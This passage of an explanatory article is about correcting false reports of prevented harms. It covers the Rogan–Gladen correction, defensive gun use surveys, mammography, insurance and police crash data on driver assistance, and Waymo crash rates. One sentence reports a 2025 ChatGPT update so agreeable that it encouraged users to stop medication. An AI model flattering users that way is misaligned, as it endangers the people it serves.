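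The total is correct only if the false reports equal the 20 missing true ones, which requires a false report rate of about 0.2%. With the original two error rates, a survey overstates prevention when fewer than 20% of users have a prevented harm, and understates it when more do. Serious crashes and suicides affect far fewer than 20% of users in any year.

### Correcting the count

Anyone who knows both error rates can undo the error. Call the share of real preventions that users report the sensitivity. The reported share is then made up of true and false reports:

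reported share = sensitivity × true share + false report rate × (1 − true share)

Solving for the true share gives:

true share = (reported share − false report rate) ÷ (sensitivity − false report rate)

In the example this is (5.75% − 5%) ÷ (80% − 5%), or 1%, which is correct. Epidemiologists call the formula the Rogan–Gladen estimator. It comes from *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978), which explained why the share of positive tests is a bad estimate of how many people have a disease. Researchers who use one AI model to grade another's answers now use the formula to correct for the grader's mistakes, as *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends.

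The correction is sensitive to the assumed error rates because it subtracts two nearly equal numbers. The table shows its estimates for the same 575 reports when those rates change slightly.

| Assumed false report rate | Sensitivity 60% | Sensitivity 80% | Sensitivity 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5% | 2.3% | 1.7% | 1.3% |
| 5.0% | 1.4% | 1.0% | 0.8% |
| 5.5% | 0.5% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| 6.0% | below zero | below zero | below zero |

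An error of half a percentage point in the false report rate changes the corrected estimate from 1% to 1.7% or 0.3%. A much larger error in the sensitivity changes it less. Even if both rates were known exactly, sampling error in a survey of 10,000 respondents would leave the estimate with a margin of about 0.6 percentage points either way.

A well-known case is the 2020 survey of Covid-19 antibodies in Santa Clara County, California. About 1.5% of the people tested were positive, while the test's false positive rate in calibration was 0.5%, according to *Bayesian Beta-Binomial Prevalence Estimation Using an Imperfect Test* (2020). That false positive rate was itself uncertain, and *Estimation of Covid-19 Prevalence from Serology Tests* (2020) found that a true prevalence of zero was statistically plausible. The estimated prevalence rose by about 1.3 points for each one-point fall in the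 assumed false positive rate, but changed little for sensitivities between 80% and 95%. The usual approximate methods can also give misleadingly narrow intervals in this situation, so *Exact Inference for Disease Prevalence Based on a Test with Unknown Specificity* (Cai, Ioannidis and colleagues, 2020) develops a method that does not rely on them.

Low sensitivity shrinks the denominator of the correction formula, which makes the correction unstable (*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, 2026). If drivers reported only 30% of real preventions, a half-point error in the false report rate would move the estimate by about two points.

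### Checking a sample against records

Researchers have to estimate the two rates from a validation sample, a group of users whose answers they check against better evidence, such as dashcam video, vehicle logs or medical charts.

The easiest first step is to check a random sample of the reports. Suppose engineers choose 200 of the 575 reports at random, look at the video and logs, and confirm 28 of them, or 14%. This suggests that about 80 of all the reports are true and the other 495 are false. Dividing 495 by the roughly 9,900 users without a prevented harm gives a false report rate of 5%. Allowing for sampling error, the number of true reports is somewhere between about 55 and 105.

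This doesn't give the sensitivity, because the unreported preventions are among the users who said nothing. Only 20 of those 9,425 users had a real prevention, so checking 1,000 at random would find about two. Starting with the logs is more efficient. Engineers can pick 100 events in which the system stepped in and the video shows a collision coming, then ask those drivers the survey question. If 80 report a prevention, the sensitivity is probably between 71% and 87%, and the corrected estimate stays between 0.9% and 1.1%.

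An analyst who can't check the survey's reports, perhaps because the cars kept no video, has to estimate the false report rate from another group of users, which requires far more people. To estimate a rate of 5% to within half a point, researchers need about 7,300 users known to have had no harm prevented. With 500 such users, the margin is nearly two points, and the corrected estimate could be anywhere from zero to 3.4%.

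Published validation samples are often much smaller than that. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used an AI model to judge whether two reviewers of a scientific paper had raised the same point, and tested it on 164 pairs of comments. The model recognised 61 of the 70 matching pairs and wrongly matched 3 of the other 94. Three errors in 94 are compatible with a false positive rate from about 1% to 9%. An estimate that imprecise may be tolerable if matches are common, but it would be useless for measuring something that happens to 1% of users. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), the false positive rate for one catalogue was estimated from only three examples, and three of the four corrected figures were negative.

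The rates also have to apply to the people in the survey. The AI reviewers study assumed that they were constant across 65,704 pairs. That is a bold assumption for drivers, because a louder alarm, a more expensive safety package or a differently worded question could each change the false report rate by more than half a percentage point.

Checkers make mistakes too. If they wrongly confirmed one false report in ten, they would count about 130 reports in the example as true instead of 80. Checkers who have already read a driver's dramatic account are probably more likely to make this mistake. The recommender study had a similar weakness because its labelling form showed people the AI's verdict before they gave their own. Engineers should therefore judge the video before reading the driver's account.

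### The ceiling on prevented harms

A simpler test needs no validation sample, because the share of users with a prevented harm can't exceed the baseline risk. In the example, at most 200 users can have had a harm prevented, but 575 report one, so at least 375 of the reports must be false.

The test can rule out impossible figures, but a figure that passes may still be too high. If the false report rate were 1%, the survey would collect 80 + 99 = 179 reports, which is below the ceiling of 200 but well above the true figure of 100.

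In a 2019 Consumer Reports survey, 60% of owners said blind spot warning had helped them avoid a crash. The oldest cars in the survey were about five years old. American police record roughly six million crashes a year, and the country has about 285 million registered vehicles. Most crashes involve two vehicles, so around 4% of vehicles are in a recorded crash each year. Lane changes and merges account for less than a tenth of recorded crashes, which puts the risk of a lane-change crash below 0.4% per vehicle per year, or 2% over five years. Even if drivers had two unrecorded lane-change crashes for every recorded one, the five-year risk would be only 6%, far below the 60% who reported avoiding a crash.

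Most cars on American roads in 2019 had no blind spot warning, so this is close to the baseline risk. If every one of the 60% had avoided a crash, these owners would, without the warning, have been at least ten times as likely as other drivers to crash while changing lanes. It is much more likely that at least nine in ten of that 60% were crediting a warning that helped but didn't prevent a crash.

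The ceiling is only as accurate as the count it is based on. The police miss many minor crashes, so the calculation above allows for unrecorded ones. When people hide a harm from the authorities, the argument can depend entirely on how many cases the official count misses.

### Surveys of defensive gun use

This happened in American research on how often people use guns to defend themselves against crime. A defensive gun use is, in effect, a reported prevention, since the person believes the gun stopped or limited a crime. The National Academies contrasted two well-known estimates of roughly 116,000 and around 2.5 million defensive uses a year.

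The larger number comes from *Armed Resistance to Crime* (Kleck and Gertz, 1995). Interviewers telephoned randomly chosen American households in early 1993 and completed 4,977 interviews. They asked whether the respondent or anyone in the household had used a gun in the past five years, "even if it was not fired", to protect themselves or their property. Those who said yes then answered detailed questions. To count as genuine, an incident had to involve contact with a person and a specific crime that the respondent thought was taking place, and the respondent had to have at least mentioned the gun or pointed it as a threat. Police, military and security work did not count. Supervisors called back every respondent who reported a case, and Kleck read all the interviews and marked 26 cases as doubtful.

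About 1.33% of the adults surveyed said they had used a gun defensively in the past year, which extrapolates to about 2.5 million uses nationally, or about 2.2 million without the doubtful cases. But 1.33% of the 4,977 respondents is only 66 people, so each represents nearly 40,000 gun uses in the larger estimate.

The lower figure comes from the National Crime Victimization Survey, which Census Bureau staff carry out for the Department of Justice. Kleck and Gertz put its estimate at 68,000 a year for assaults and robberies, or about 80,000 with burglaries. They had good reason to think this far too low. The interviewers know each respondent's name and address. They ask about self-protection only if the respondent has already mentioned a crime, and they never ask directly about guns. Most violent crimes in the survey took place away from home, where few people could legally carry a gun at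 the time, so a victim who mentioned using one would often have been admitting to a crime.

David Hemenway, a public health researcher at Harvard, replied in the same journal in 1997 with the false report argument. In one of his illustrations, two respondents really had used a gun and 64 wrongly said they had, so the survey's figure was 33 times the true one. A false report rate of only 1.3% is enough to produce this error. Hemenway compared the problem to surveys in which people report contact with alien spacecraft. He also applied ceiling tests and found that the Kleck–Gertz figures implied more defensive gun uses during burglaries than the crime survey's total number of burglaries of occupied homes, and more people shot by defenders than seemed consistent with hospital records.

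In their reply, *The Illegitimacy of One-Sided Speculation*, Kleck and Gertz (1997) agreed that some reports were false but argued that false denials were more common. A person who invented an incident had to answer as many as 19 questions consistently for a stranger on the telephone, whereas a person with something to hide only had to say "No". They also argued that respondents who wanted to look heroic would have told more dramatic stories, yet only 3% described a shoot-out and only about one in six said that the other person had a gun.

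Kleck and Gertz also offered a counter-example in which 48 people truthfully report a gun use, 48 conceal one and 10 invent one, so the survey understates gun use. Their numbers are slightly inconsistent, since 58 reports from 5,000 people is 1.16%, not the 1.32% they give, but such an undercount is possible in principle. Whether the survey overstates or understates gun use depends on whether the false report rate is nearer 1.3% or 0.2%.

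Their evidence for the lower figure came from studies that compared what people said about drug use with tests of their hair or urine. In one group of 114 arrestees, 61 of the 85 who tested positive for cocaine had denied using it, and none of the 29 who tested negative had claimed to. This is good evidence that people hide illegal behaviour, but it reveals very little about how often they claim things that didn't happen. If 1.3% of non-users falsely claimed to have used cocaine, a group of 29 would include no false claims about two times in three. People under arrest also have much less reason to invent cocaine use than gun owners have to describe a successful defence.

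Kleck and Gertz had a stronger answer to the ceiling tests, which was that the official counts are not true upper limits. The crime survey misses crimes, especially those in which the victim also broke the law, and a wounded burglar may avoid the hospital because doctors must report gunshot wounds. *The gun debate's new mythical number* points out that their estimate of 2.5 million defensive gun uses a year is well above the estimated 1.3 million crimes committed with a firearm. But the number of firearm crimes is not an upper limit either, because most of the defenders in their survey faced someone without a gun.

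Kleck and Gertz also pointed to a later national survey sponsored by the National Institute of Justice that produced a very similar estimate of 2.45 million. But two surveys that ask similar questions are likely to have similar false report rates, so their agreement doesn't rule out a shared error. *Defensive Gun Uses*, which analyses that later survey, concludes instead that a small proportion of false reports can greatly inflate the estimate even if no real defender reports their gun use.

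Kleck and Gertz found that asking about the past year gave a higher annual estimate than asking about the past five years and dividing by five. They attributed the difference to forgetting, and drivers quickly forget near-accidents, which shows that forgetting can be large. But if a fixed share of people say yes by mistake whatever period the question covers, dividing by five would also make the annual estimate from the five-year question lower.

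Hemenway's argument seems more important, because a false report rate that nobody had measured could account for nearly the whole figure. His argument doesn't show that the crime survey is right, and the true number could be well above its estimate. Neither side had a validation sample. Calling respondents back can catch an interviewer who made up an answer, but a respondent who invented a story can repeat it.

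The crime survey asks about self-protection only after someone has described a crime, so few respondents get the chance to make a false report. A survey of drivers could likewise ask what the car did only after a driver has described a dangerous event.

### Women whose cancer was found by screening

Many women whose breast cancer was found by a routine mammogram say the test saved their lives. Researchers could work out how often this is true without asking the women. Welch and Frankel (2011), in *Likelihood That a Woman With Screen-Detected Breast Cancer*, divided the number of deaths that screening prevents by the number of cancers it finds.

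Welch and Frankel's main example is an American woman aged 50. According to national cancer data, her chance of developing breast cancer in the next ten years is 2,990 in 100,000. Mammograms find about 64% of the cancers in her age group, or 1,910 per 100,000 women. Her chance of dying of breast cancer within 20 years is 990 in 100,000. Welch and Frankel assumed that screening had already cut this risk by 20%, so without screening it would have been 990 ÷ 0.8, or about 1,240. Screening therefore prevents about 250 deaths per 100,000 women, which is 13% of the 1,910 screen-detected cancers. This means that mammograms saved the lives of about one in eight women whose cancer was found by screening.

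Some of the others would have had the same outcome if they had found the cancer later, because it would still have been treatable or would have been fatal anyway. The rest are overdiagnosed, meaning that the cancer would never have caused symptoms or death. An overdiagnosed woman is diagnosed, treated and recovers well, just like a woman whose life the test saved, and neither she nor her doctor can tell whether she was saved or overdiagnosed.

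The result depends most on how much screening reduces deaths. If the reduction is 25%, the 13% rises to 17%, and if it is 5%, it falls to 3%. For women of 40, 60 and 70, the figure stayed below 25% under every assumption. Welch and Frankel thought the true figure was probably well below 10%, because the large reductions came from old trials and treatment had improved since. They also made several choices that favour screening, such as assuming that all women already had mammograms. However, the 64% came from patients' own accounts of how their cancer was found, and if the true share were 50%, the 13% would become 17%. The calculation also treats the net reduction in deaths as the number of lives saved, which requires assuming that screening itself causes no breast cancer deaths (monotonicity).

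Keen and Keen (2009), in *What is the point*, had made a similar calculation and got 4.3% for women starting at 50, also assuming a 20% reduction in deaths. They counted cancers and deaths over the same 15 years, whereas Welch and Frankel counted ten years of cancers and 20 years of deaths. Keen and Keen's shorter follow-up leaves out deaths that screening near the end of the 15 years would prevent later. Both choices of period are reasonable, but they gave answers that differ by a factor of three. Either answer implies that screening did not save most of the women.

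Welch and Frankel describe a cycle in which more screening finds more cancers, more survivors credit the test, and their stories encourage more screening. The Vermont Health Care Innovation Project's *Quality and Performance Measures Work Group Meeting Agenda* (2014) includes their paper among those for a discussion of whether mammography rates should remain a measure of the quality of care.

The method works for any system that raises alarms, provided that a trial or a good comparison has already measured its effectiveness. If the system in the running example sounded an alarm for 2,000 of its 10,000 users and prevented 100 harms, it saved 5% of the people who heard an alarm. Without more evidence about her case, a driver who says that the alarm saved her life has a 5% chance of being right.

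### What uncorrected reports can do

Reports can still show whether one version of a system prevents more harm than another, even if nobody knows the error rates, as long as the rates are the same for both versions. The false reports then largely cancel out in the comparison. Suppose a new version raises the true share of users with a prevented harm from 1% to 1.5%. The reported share then rises from 5.75% to about 6.1%. It moves in the right direction, but by only about 7%, while the true share rises by half. A company would have to survey more than 60,000 users of each version to detect this difference reliably.

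The false report rate must also stay very steady. If the new version has a louder alarm that raises the rate from 5% to 5.4%, the reported share will go up by the same amount even if the new version prevents no more crashes than the old one. Researchers could check for this by asking about a feature that the car doesn't have. Any owner who credits the missing feature with preventing a crash is making a false report, and a change in the number of such owners would be a sign that the comparison is unreliable.

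Comparisons between groups of users work similarly. In *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025) study databases of complaints about harm, for example from vaccines or loan decisions, and ask whether a group sends in more than its share of the reports. They show that an analyst can draw conclusions without knowing the reporting rates, as long as there is a limit on how much those rates differ. If no group is more than 25% likelier than average to report a real harm, and one group sends in 1.75 times its expected share of the reports, its true risk is at least 1.4 times the average. Their formula for a group's actual rate of harm is a version of the Rogan–Gladen correction.

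When most reports of prevented harms are false, this approach won't exaggerate the difference between groups as long as its assumption holds, but it will miss most of that difference. In the running example, a group with twice the average number of real preventions would send in only about 13% more reports than average, so the analyst could conclude only that the group's real prevention rate was at least 1.13 times the average.

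Reports are most useful for deciding what to investigate. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2026) proposes permanent channels through which people affected by an AI system can report problems to an organisation that combines the reports and acts when a pattern appears. The proposal follows the American system for reporting vaccine side effects. Staff there look for side effects that are reported unusually often with a particular vaccine and then study them properly, because a single report is not proof. After doctors noticed cases of heart inflammation following Covid-19 vaccination, analysis of the reports helped to show that the extra risk was mainly in younger men.

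AI companies already respond to reports informally. In April 2025 an update made ChatGPT so agreeable that it encouraged some users to stop taking their medication. Users complained on social media, and OpenAI withdrew the update about a week later. Dai and colleagues point out that this problem was easy to notice and fun to share, and that a less noticeable fault affecting a small group might never have attracted attention.

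Dai and colleagues' proposal concerns harms that a system causes, but a channel for reported preventions could work similarly. A driver who presses a button to say "the car just saved me" gives the manufacturer a reason to save the video and sensor data from that minute before the car overwrites them. Twenty such reports from one junction are a reason to examine the junction, even if most of the drivers would have stopped in time anyway. Dai and colleagues also suggest that organisations verify a subset of reports. With preventions, each checked report would also add to the validation sample.

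## Insurance claims and crash records

Checking each driver's report requires video or logs that many cars don't save. But insurers and police keep records of crashes, which analysts can use to estimate how many were prevented without relying on drivers' opinions. If 1,000 cars without a safety system have 40 crashes in a year and 1,000 similar cars with it have 30, the net benefit is about ten fewer crashes. The estimate is sound only if the two groups of cars are similar and their crashes are equally likely to be recorded.

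### Claims per insured vehicle-year

The Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI), a nonprofit, collects claims data from American insurers. Its partner organisation, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), interviewed the Volvo, Dodge and Jeep owners. HLDI measures exposure in insured vehicle-years. One car insured for a year, or two cars insured for six months each, makes one vehicle-year. Claim frequency is the number of claims divided by the number of vehicle-years.

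In American car insurance, claims under each type of coverage reflect different harms. Collision coverage pays for damage to the policyholder's own car. Property damage liability pays for damage an at-fault driver does to other people's vehicles and property, and bodily injury liability pays for injuries to other people. A driver who runs into the car ahead is usually at fault, so a system that prevents such crashes should mainly reduce the two kinds of liability claim.

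Cars with and without a feature also differ in who drives them and where. HLDI therefore fits a regression, a statistical model that estimates the effect of each factor while holding the others constant:

log(expected claims per vehicle-year) = base level + effects of driver, place and car + b × (1 if the car has the feature, 0 if not)

The model assumes that claims are rare, independent events that follow a Poisson distribution. It estimates effects on the logarithm of claim frequency, so a feature with coefficient b multiplies claim frequency by e^b. For Mazda's simplest package, b for collision claims was −0.0265, which means 2.6% fewer claims. The model controls for the car's model and year, the calendar year, the state, vehicles per square mile in the area, the policy's deductible, and the driver's age, sex and marital status. These controls matter because their effects are often much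 larger than the feature's. Drivers under 25 had 30% more collision claims than drivers in their thirties, and single drivers had 20% more than married ones.

HLDI's *2015–23 Mazda advanced driver assistance systems* (2025) draws on 11.3 million vehicle-years of collision coverage. Mazda supplied the identification numbers of the cars that had each feature. Because Mazda sells many features together, HLDI compared cars that had one of six packages, each adding to the one before, with cars that had none of the features.

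| Package | What it adds | Collision claims | Property damage liability claims | Injury liability claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Automatic braking and forward-collision warning | −3% | −13% | −9% |
| B | Adaptive cruise control, lane departure warning, automatic high beams | −4% | −16% | −18% |
| C | Steering that helps keep the car in its lane | −5% | −19% | −21% |
| D | Braking for pedestrians | −16% | −30% | not significant |
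| E | Alert for a tired or distracted driver | −13% | −23% | not significant |
| F | Automatic braking in reverse | −17% | −39% | −21%, not significant |

The differences between rows reflect more than the added features, because the larger packages came on newer cars, whose automatic braking was also better. Package E did no better than D, and HLDI suggests that E's added alert, which works only after about 20 minutes at 41 to 86 mph, may operate too rarely to affect claims.

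Packages C and F were both associated with 21% fewer injury claims, but only the figure for C was statistically significant. Package F accounted for just 2% of the insured vehicle-years. A shortage of cars without the features can also make an estimate imprecise. Package D had more than twice as many insured vehicle-years as package A, yet the margin of error on its effect on collision claims was about nine times as wide. The 16% reduction for package D could be anything from 7% to 25%. Nearly all newer Mazdas had automatic braking, so HLDI had few similar cars without it for comparison.

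The data HLDI gets from insurers also don't include the type of crash. The 13% reduction for package A is for all property damage liability claims, including those for sideswipes and parking mishaps that automatic braking can't affect. The reduction in the crashes the system targets must therefore be larger.

### Cars that differ in more than the feature

The model can control only for differences that the insurers record. Honda's LaneWatch, a camera that shows the driver the passenger-side lane when she signals, is an example of the problem. HLDI's *Impact of Honda Accord collision avoidance features on claim frequency* (2021) covers about 4.5 million vehicle-years of 2013 to 2015 Accords. Cars with LaneWatch had 9% to 13% fewer property damage liability claims, depending on the driver's age. For drivers aged 25 to 64, the 95% interval ran from 7.5% to 11.2%, so chance is very unlikely to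 explain the reduction.

However, Honda fitted LaneWatch only to certain trim levels (versions of the car). People who buy a more expensive version may drive more carefully or park in safer places, which would make the camera look more effective than it is. HLDI checked this in a supplementary analysis by adding claims for 2012 Accords, which came in comparable trim levels but had none of the features. In this analysis, forward-collision warning still showed a benefit, but LaneWatch did not, and cars that had it showed more property damage liability claims than expected.

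The estimated effect can change sign. Suppose, as an invented example, that the expensive versions had 11% fewer claims than the cheap ones in 2012, before any of them had the camera, and 9% fewer afterwards. The gap narrowed when the camera arrived, so the camera is estimated to increase claims by about 2% (0.91 ÷ 0.89 = 1.02). Using the later figures alone, the estimate would have been a 9% reduction. The check assumes that the difference between buyers of the two versions stayed the same, which is plausible over a few years but not certain.

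The Mazda results could contain similar errors. Mazdas with both blind spot detection and rear cross-traffic alert had nearly 10% fewer property damage liability claims, about the same as LaneWatch's false benefit. These features were present for 86% of the exposure, so most of the cars without them were probably cheaper versions. Mazdas with a system for displaying traffic signs had 6% more property damage liability claims, a statistically significant increase. Displaying traffic signs is unlikely to cause that many crashes, so the 6% may roughly indicate how far unrecorded differences between cars can shift a result.

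A better test is to check whether claims also fall when the feature can't affect them. HLDI had earlier studied Mazda 3 cars with headlights that turn with the steering wheel, and found that claims fell significantly at night, with no significant differences during the day. If more careful buyers had caused the reduction, daytime claims should have fallen too.

### Quasi-induced exposure

Police records give the type of crash but usually not how far each car had travelled. If cars with automatic braking had fewer crashes, they may simply have been driven less. Quasi-induced exposure solves this problem by using one type of crash to estimate how much the cars were on the road.

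The analyst starts by choosing a relevant crash, which the system ought to prevent, and a control crash, which it ought not to affect. For automatic braking, the relevant crash is running into the back of another vehicle. The control crash is being struck from behind, which depends mostly on how much a car drives in traffic and on the behaviour of other drivers. The analyst counts both types for cars with the system and cars without it, and divides the relevant crashes by the control crashes in each group. Here is an invented example:

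| | Struck another car from behind (relevant) | Was struck from behind (control) | Relevant ÷ control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars with automatic braking | 240 | 400 | 0.6 |
| Cars without it | 900 | 750 | 1.2 |

Dividing the two ratios gives the odds ratio, and subtracting that from 1 gives the effectiveness:

odds ratio = 0.6 ÷ 1.2 = 0.5

effectiveness = 1 − 0.5 = 50%

The table also gives the number of missing crashes. If automatic braking had no effect, the cars that had it would have struck others 1.2 times as often as they were struck, or 480 times. They struck others 240 times, so 240 crashes are missing. The method needs no mileage figures because driving twice as far would have doubled both counts for these cars and left the ratio at 0.6.

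*Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025) applied this method to data from the Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety (PARTS), through which the American road safety regulator and 11 car manufacturers share data. The nonprofit company MITRE runs the partnership and did the analysis. PARTS combined manufacturers' records of the equipment on 98 million vehicles, from model years 2015 to 2023, with police crash reports from 16 states, and 7.7 million crash-involved vehicles appeared in both sources. It calculated the odds ratio with a regression that adjusts for the driver's age and sex, alcohol, weather, speed limit, vehicle type and other factors.

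Automatic braking reduced front-to-rear crashes by 49.1%, with a 95% interval of 48.5% to 49.7%. The reduction was 55.3% for crashes with moderate or worse injuries and 41.8% for crashes with serious or fatal injuries, which more often involve high speeds or impaired drivers. Newer systems reduced crashes more, by 51.6% for model years 2021 to 2023 compared with 45.5% for 2015 to 2017.

The other systems PARTS studied had much smaller effects. Automatic braking designed to detect pedestrians reduced injury crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and other people outside vehicles by 8.5%, with an interval of 3.6% to 13.2%. Lane departure warning alone reduced crashes in which a single vehicle leaves the road by an estimated 2%, which was not statistically significant. Cars that also steered to stay in their lane had 5.3% fewer of these crashes.

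PARTS's result for automatic braking is compatible with HLDI's much smaller one. If front-to-rear crashes produce about a quarter of property damage liability claims, and automatic braking prevents half of such crashes, it will reduce those claims by around 13%.

### Crash records beside owners' answers

In its 2019 survey, Consumer Reports asked owners whether each feature had helped them avoid a crash. The table compares their answers with the reductions that PARTS and HLDI found.

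| Feature | Owners who said it helped them avoid a crash | Reduction in relevant police-reported crashes | Reduction in property damage liability claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind spot warning | 60% | not studied | 10%, together with rear cross-traffic alert |
| Rear cross-traffic alert | 52% | not studied | 10%, together with blind spot warning |
| Forward-collision warning and automatic braking | 47% | 49% | 13% |
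| Lane departure warning and lane keeping | 31% | 5%, and no significant reduction for the warning alone | not measured separately |

The 47% and 49% for automatic braking are close only by coincidence, because the first is a share of owners and the second is a share of the crashes that would otherwise have happened. Comparing them requires the baseline risk of a rear-end crash, which can be calculated in the same way as for lane-change crashes. Rear-end crashes make up nearly three in ten recorded crashes, so about 0.6% of vehicles run into the back of another in a recorded crash each year, or 3% over five years. Preventing half of these crashes would spare about 1.5% of owners a crash. Even if there were two unrecorded crashes for every recorded one, automatic braking would have spared fewer than 5% of owners, about a tenth of the share who credited it.

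Lane systems rank last in both owners' reports and the records. The two sources differ on whether blind spot warning or automatic braking helps more. Owners see blind spot warnings far more often, but most of those warnings are about a car the driver would have seen in the mirror or by looking over her shoulder. Automatic braking activates rarely, but often because the driver has done nothing, so each activation is much more likely to prevent a crash.

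The ranking also depends on the source of the records. According to IIHS's *Safety benefits stack up from driver assistance features* (2026), low-speed incidents in car parks account for most insurance claims. Police seldom record them. Rear cross-traffic alert and automatic braking in reverse target these incidents, so both can look valuable in claims data and nearly useless in police data. An owner who says cross-traffic alert prevented a crash may be right, but the survey doesn't distinguish a scraped bumper from a serious collision.

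### Weak points in the records

HLDI and PARTS have data on which features each car had when it left the factory, but not on whether they were on at the time of the crash. Their results therefore measure the effect of installing a feature, given that some drivers turn it off. This is the right measure for a regulator deciding whether every new car should have the feature, but it understates what the feature does for a driver who leaves it on, particularly with lane keeping, which drivers use less than other features.

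Drivers report only about half of all crashes to the police, which biases a comparison if cars with and without a system have different reporting rates. A system that slows a car before impact can turn a crash that drivers would have reported into a bump that they ignore. The crash is then missing from police records, as if the system had prevented it. PARTS acknowledges that it can't separate crashes that didn't happen from crashes that did less harm. Insurance claims can be biased in the opposite direction, because sensors in the bumper make minor damage more expensive to repair and so give the owner of an equipped car more reason to claim. Property damage liability claims largely avoid this problem because they are for damage to someone else's property.

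PARTS had the same shortage of unequipped newer cars as HLDI. About half of the crash-involved cars from model year 2019 lacked automatic braking, but in later model years too few did for a good comparison. Newer cars tend to crash less even without the feature. PARTS therefore measured how the odds changed from one model year to the next among cars without automatic braking, from 2015 to 2019, and assumed that the same trend continued. For example, if the odds had fallen by 3% with each model year, PARTS would attribute a drop of about 9% between 2019 and 2022 cars to reasons other than automatic braking and deduct it from the benefit. Nobody can check whether the trend continued, because there are hardly any newer cars without the feature. The very narrow interval around 49.1% accounts for chance but not for an error in this assumption.

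The control crashes can also introduce error. Suppose that automatic braking sometimes stops a car needlessly and another car hits it from behind. In the invented example, this might raise the control crashes of equipped cars from 400 to 440. The ratio would fall to 240 ÷ 440 = 0.55, and the estimated effectiveness would rise from 50% to 55%, so the 40 crashes the system caused would make it look more effective. PARTS cites a separate comparison, based on individual cars' mileage, as evidence that being struck from behind is a sound control. It also warns that this control suits road-departure crashes less well, because they happen more often on fast rural roads, where few cars are struck from behind.

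Liability claims would miss the same harms from needless braking, because the insurer of the driver behind usually pays. Claims for injuries to a car's own occupants would record some of them. In the Mazda study, package A made no significant difference to those claims, although it significantly reduced injury claims by other people. This difference is a reason to look at both kinds of claim before calling the liability figure a net benefit, though it doesn't show that needless braking injures many people.

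### Waymo and human drivers

Researchers have to compare driverless taxis with human drivers because there is no version of the taxi without the technology. Waymo, a sister company of Google, publishes the number of miles its cars travel without a driver. Companies that run such cars must report their crashes to the federal regulator, and until June 2025 they had to report almost any physical contact. Human drivers usually have to report a crash to the police only if it causes an injury or damage above a threshold, often $1,000, and many don't report even those crashes.

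Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, had to make these two sets of records comparable. The three IIHS researchers removed duplicates from 1,692 federal reports from July 2021 to December 2024, which left 977 incidents. They excluded incidents that happened off public roads or while a human was driving, incidents that were not really crashes, and two incidents with no usable description. For each of the remaining 736, they read the company's account and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police if the car had had no expensive sensors and no company name on its side. An inflated airbag always counted as reportable, but a complaint of pain from someone who then left the scene usually did not. An answer stood if at least two of the three agreed, and all three discussed the rest.

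Of the 736 incidents, 159 were judged reportable or possibly reportable, and 64 of these involved Waymo cars with no driver. Waymo's cars had covered about 50 million driverless miles, so their rate was 1.28 crashes per million miles. Human drivers in the same areas had 4.06 police-reported crashes per million miles, not counting motorways, which Waymo's driverless cars did not use at the time. Waymo's rate was therefore 68% lower, with a 95% interval of 60% to 75%.

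The result depends heavily on which crashes the researchers judged a person would have reported. The 736 incidents included 372 with driverless Waymo cars. Counting all 372 would give 7.4 crashes per million miles, more than 80% above the human rate, but this is plainly unfair to Waymo because it compares every scrape with only the crashes that people report. Counting only the 25 that the researchers were confident a person would have reported would give a rate 88% below the human one. Teoh and colleagues chose a cautious figure between the two by including the "maybe" cases. They also found that the federal reports mentioned the police for 68% of the incidents judged reportable, 42% of the "maybe" cases and 16% of the others. The judgements therefore reflect real differences in seriousness, though another team could draw the line elsewhere.

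At the human rate, 50 million miles would have produced about 203 crashes, 139 more than Waymo's 64, but that doesn't mean Waymo prevented 139 crashes. The car was empty in 31 of the 64. Human taxi drivers also travel without passengers between fares, but if robotaxis add trips that nobody would otherwise have made, those miles add crashes without replacing any. Empty cars also partly explain why Waymo's rate of injury crashes was 81% lower, since there was nobody inside to injure.

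The comparison also doesn't fully account for differences in the roads driven. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes were on roads with a speed limit of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of the human drivers' crashes, and the researchers had no mileage data by speed limit to correct for this. Results also varied by city, with Waymo's rate 76% lower than human drivers' in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco, and 3% higher in Austin, where it had only two crashes. The human average includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers, so the study gives little evidence of how Waymo compares with a sober, attentive driver.

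The study also allows a small test of quasi-induced exposure, because it has both mileage and crash types. Per mile, Waymo's cars ran into the back of another vehicle 91% less often than human drivers did. They were also struck from behind 40% less often, although the interval just includes no difference. In two-vehicle crashes, Waymo's cars struck another from behind twice and were struck 13 times, while for human drivers the two counts are equal. The odds ratio is 2 ÷ 13, or 0.15, which gives an effectiveness of 85% instead of 91%. If a car's way of driving also protects it from being struck from behind, using those crashes as the control understates the benefit. Two crashes are too few to estimate the size of the error reliably, but they show that the control suits a braking system better than a system that does all the driving.

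This method will become impractical as the fleet grows, because people must read every account. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) calls for better federal data collection. Teoh and colleagues want companies to report their mileage by month and place, and to describe damage in standard categories. No other company's mileage was available for the study, so nobody could calculate a crash rate for Cruise, a rival that had 41 reportable driverless crashes and stopped driverless operations in October 2023.

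### Why a discount is not a measurement

Insurers lose money when they misjudge risk, but a discount for a safety system is not independent evidence that the system works if it is based on the manufacturer's own data. In January 2026 the American insurer Lemonade began charging about half its usual rate per mile when Tesla's Full Self-Driving software is on, although a human must still supervise it. *Lemonade expands Tesla FSD insurance to Colorado* (Recamara, 2026) reports that Lemonade connects to each car, records which miles the software drove and applies the discount automatically, which gives it better information about use than HLDI or PARTS had. But the size of the discount is based on Lemonade's interpretation of Tesla's safety data, and *Senators Ask for Review of Tesla's 'Full Self-Driving' Safety Data* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that two US senators have asked the road safety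 regulator to examine Tesla's published crash statistics.

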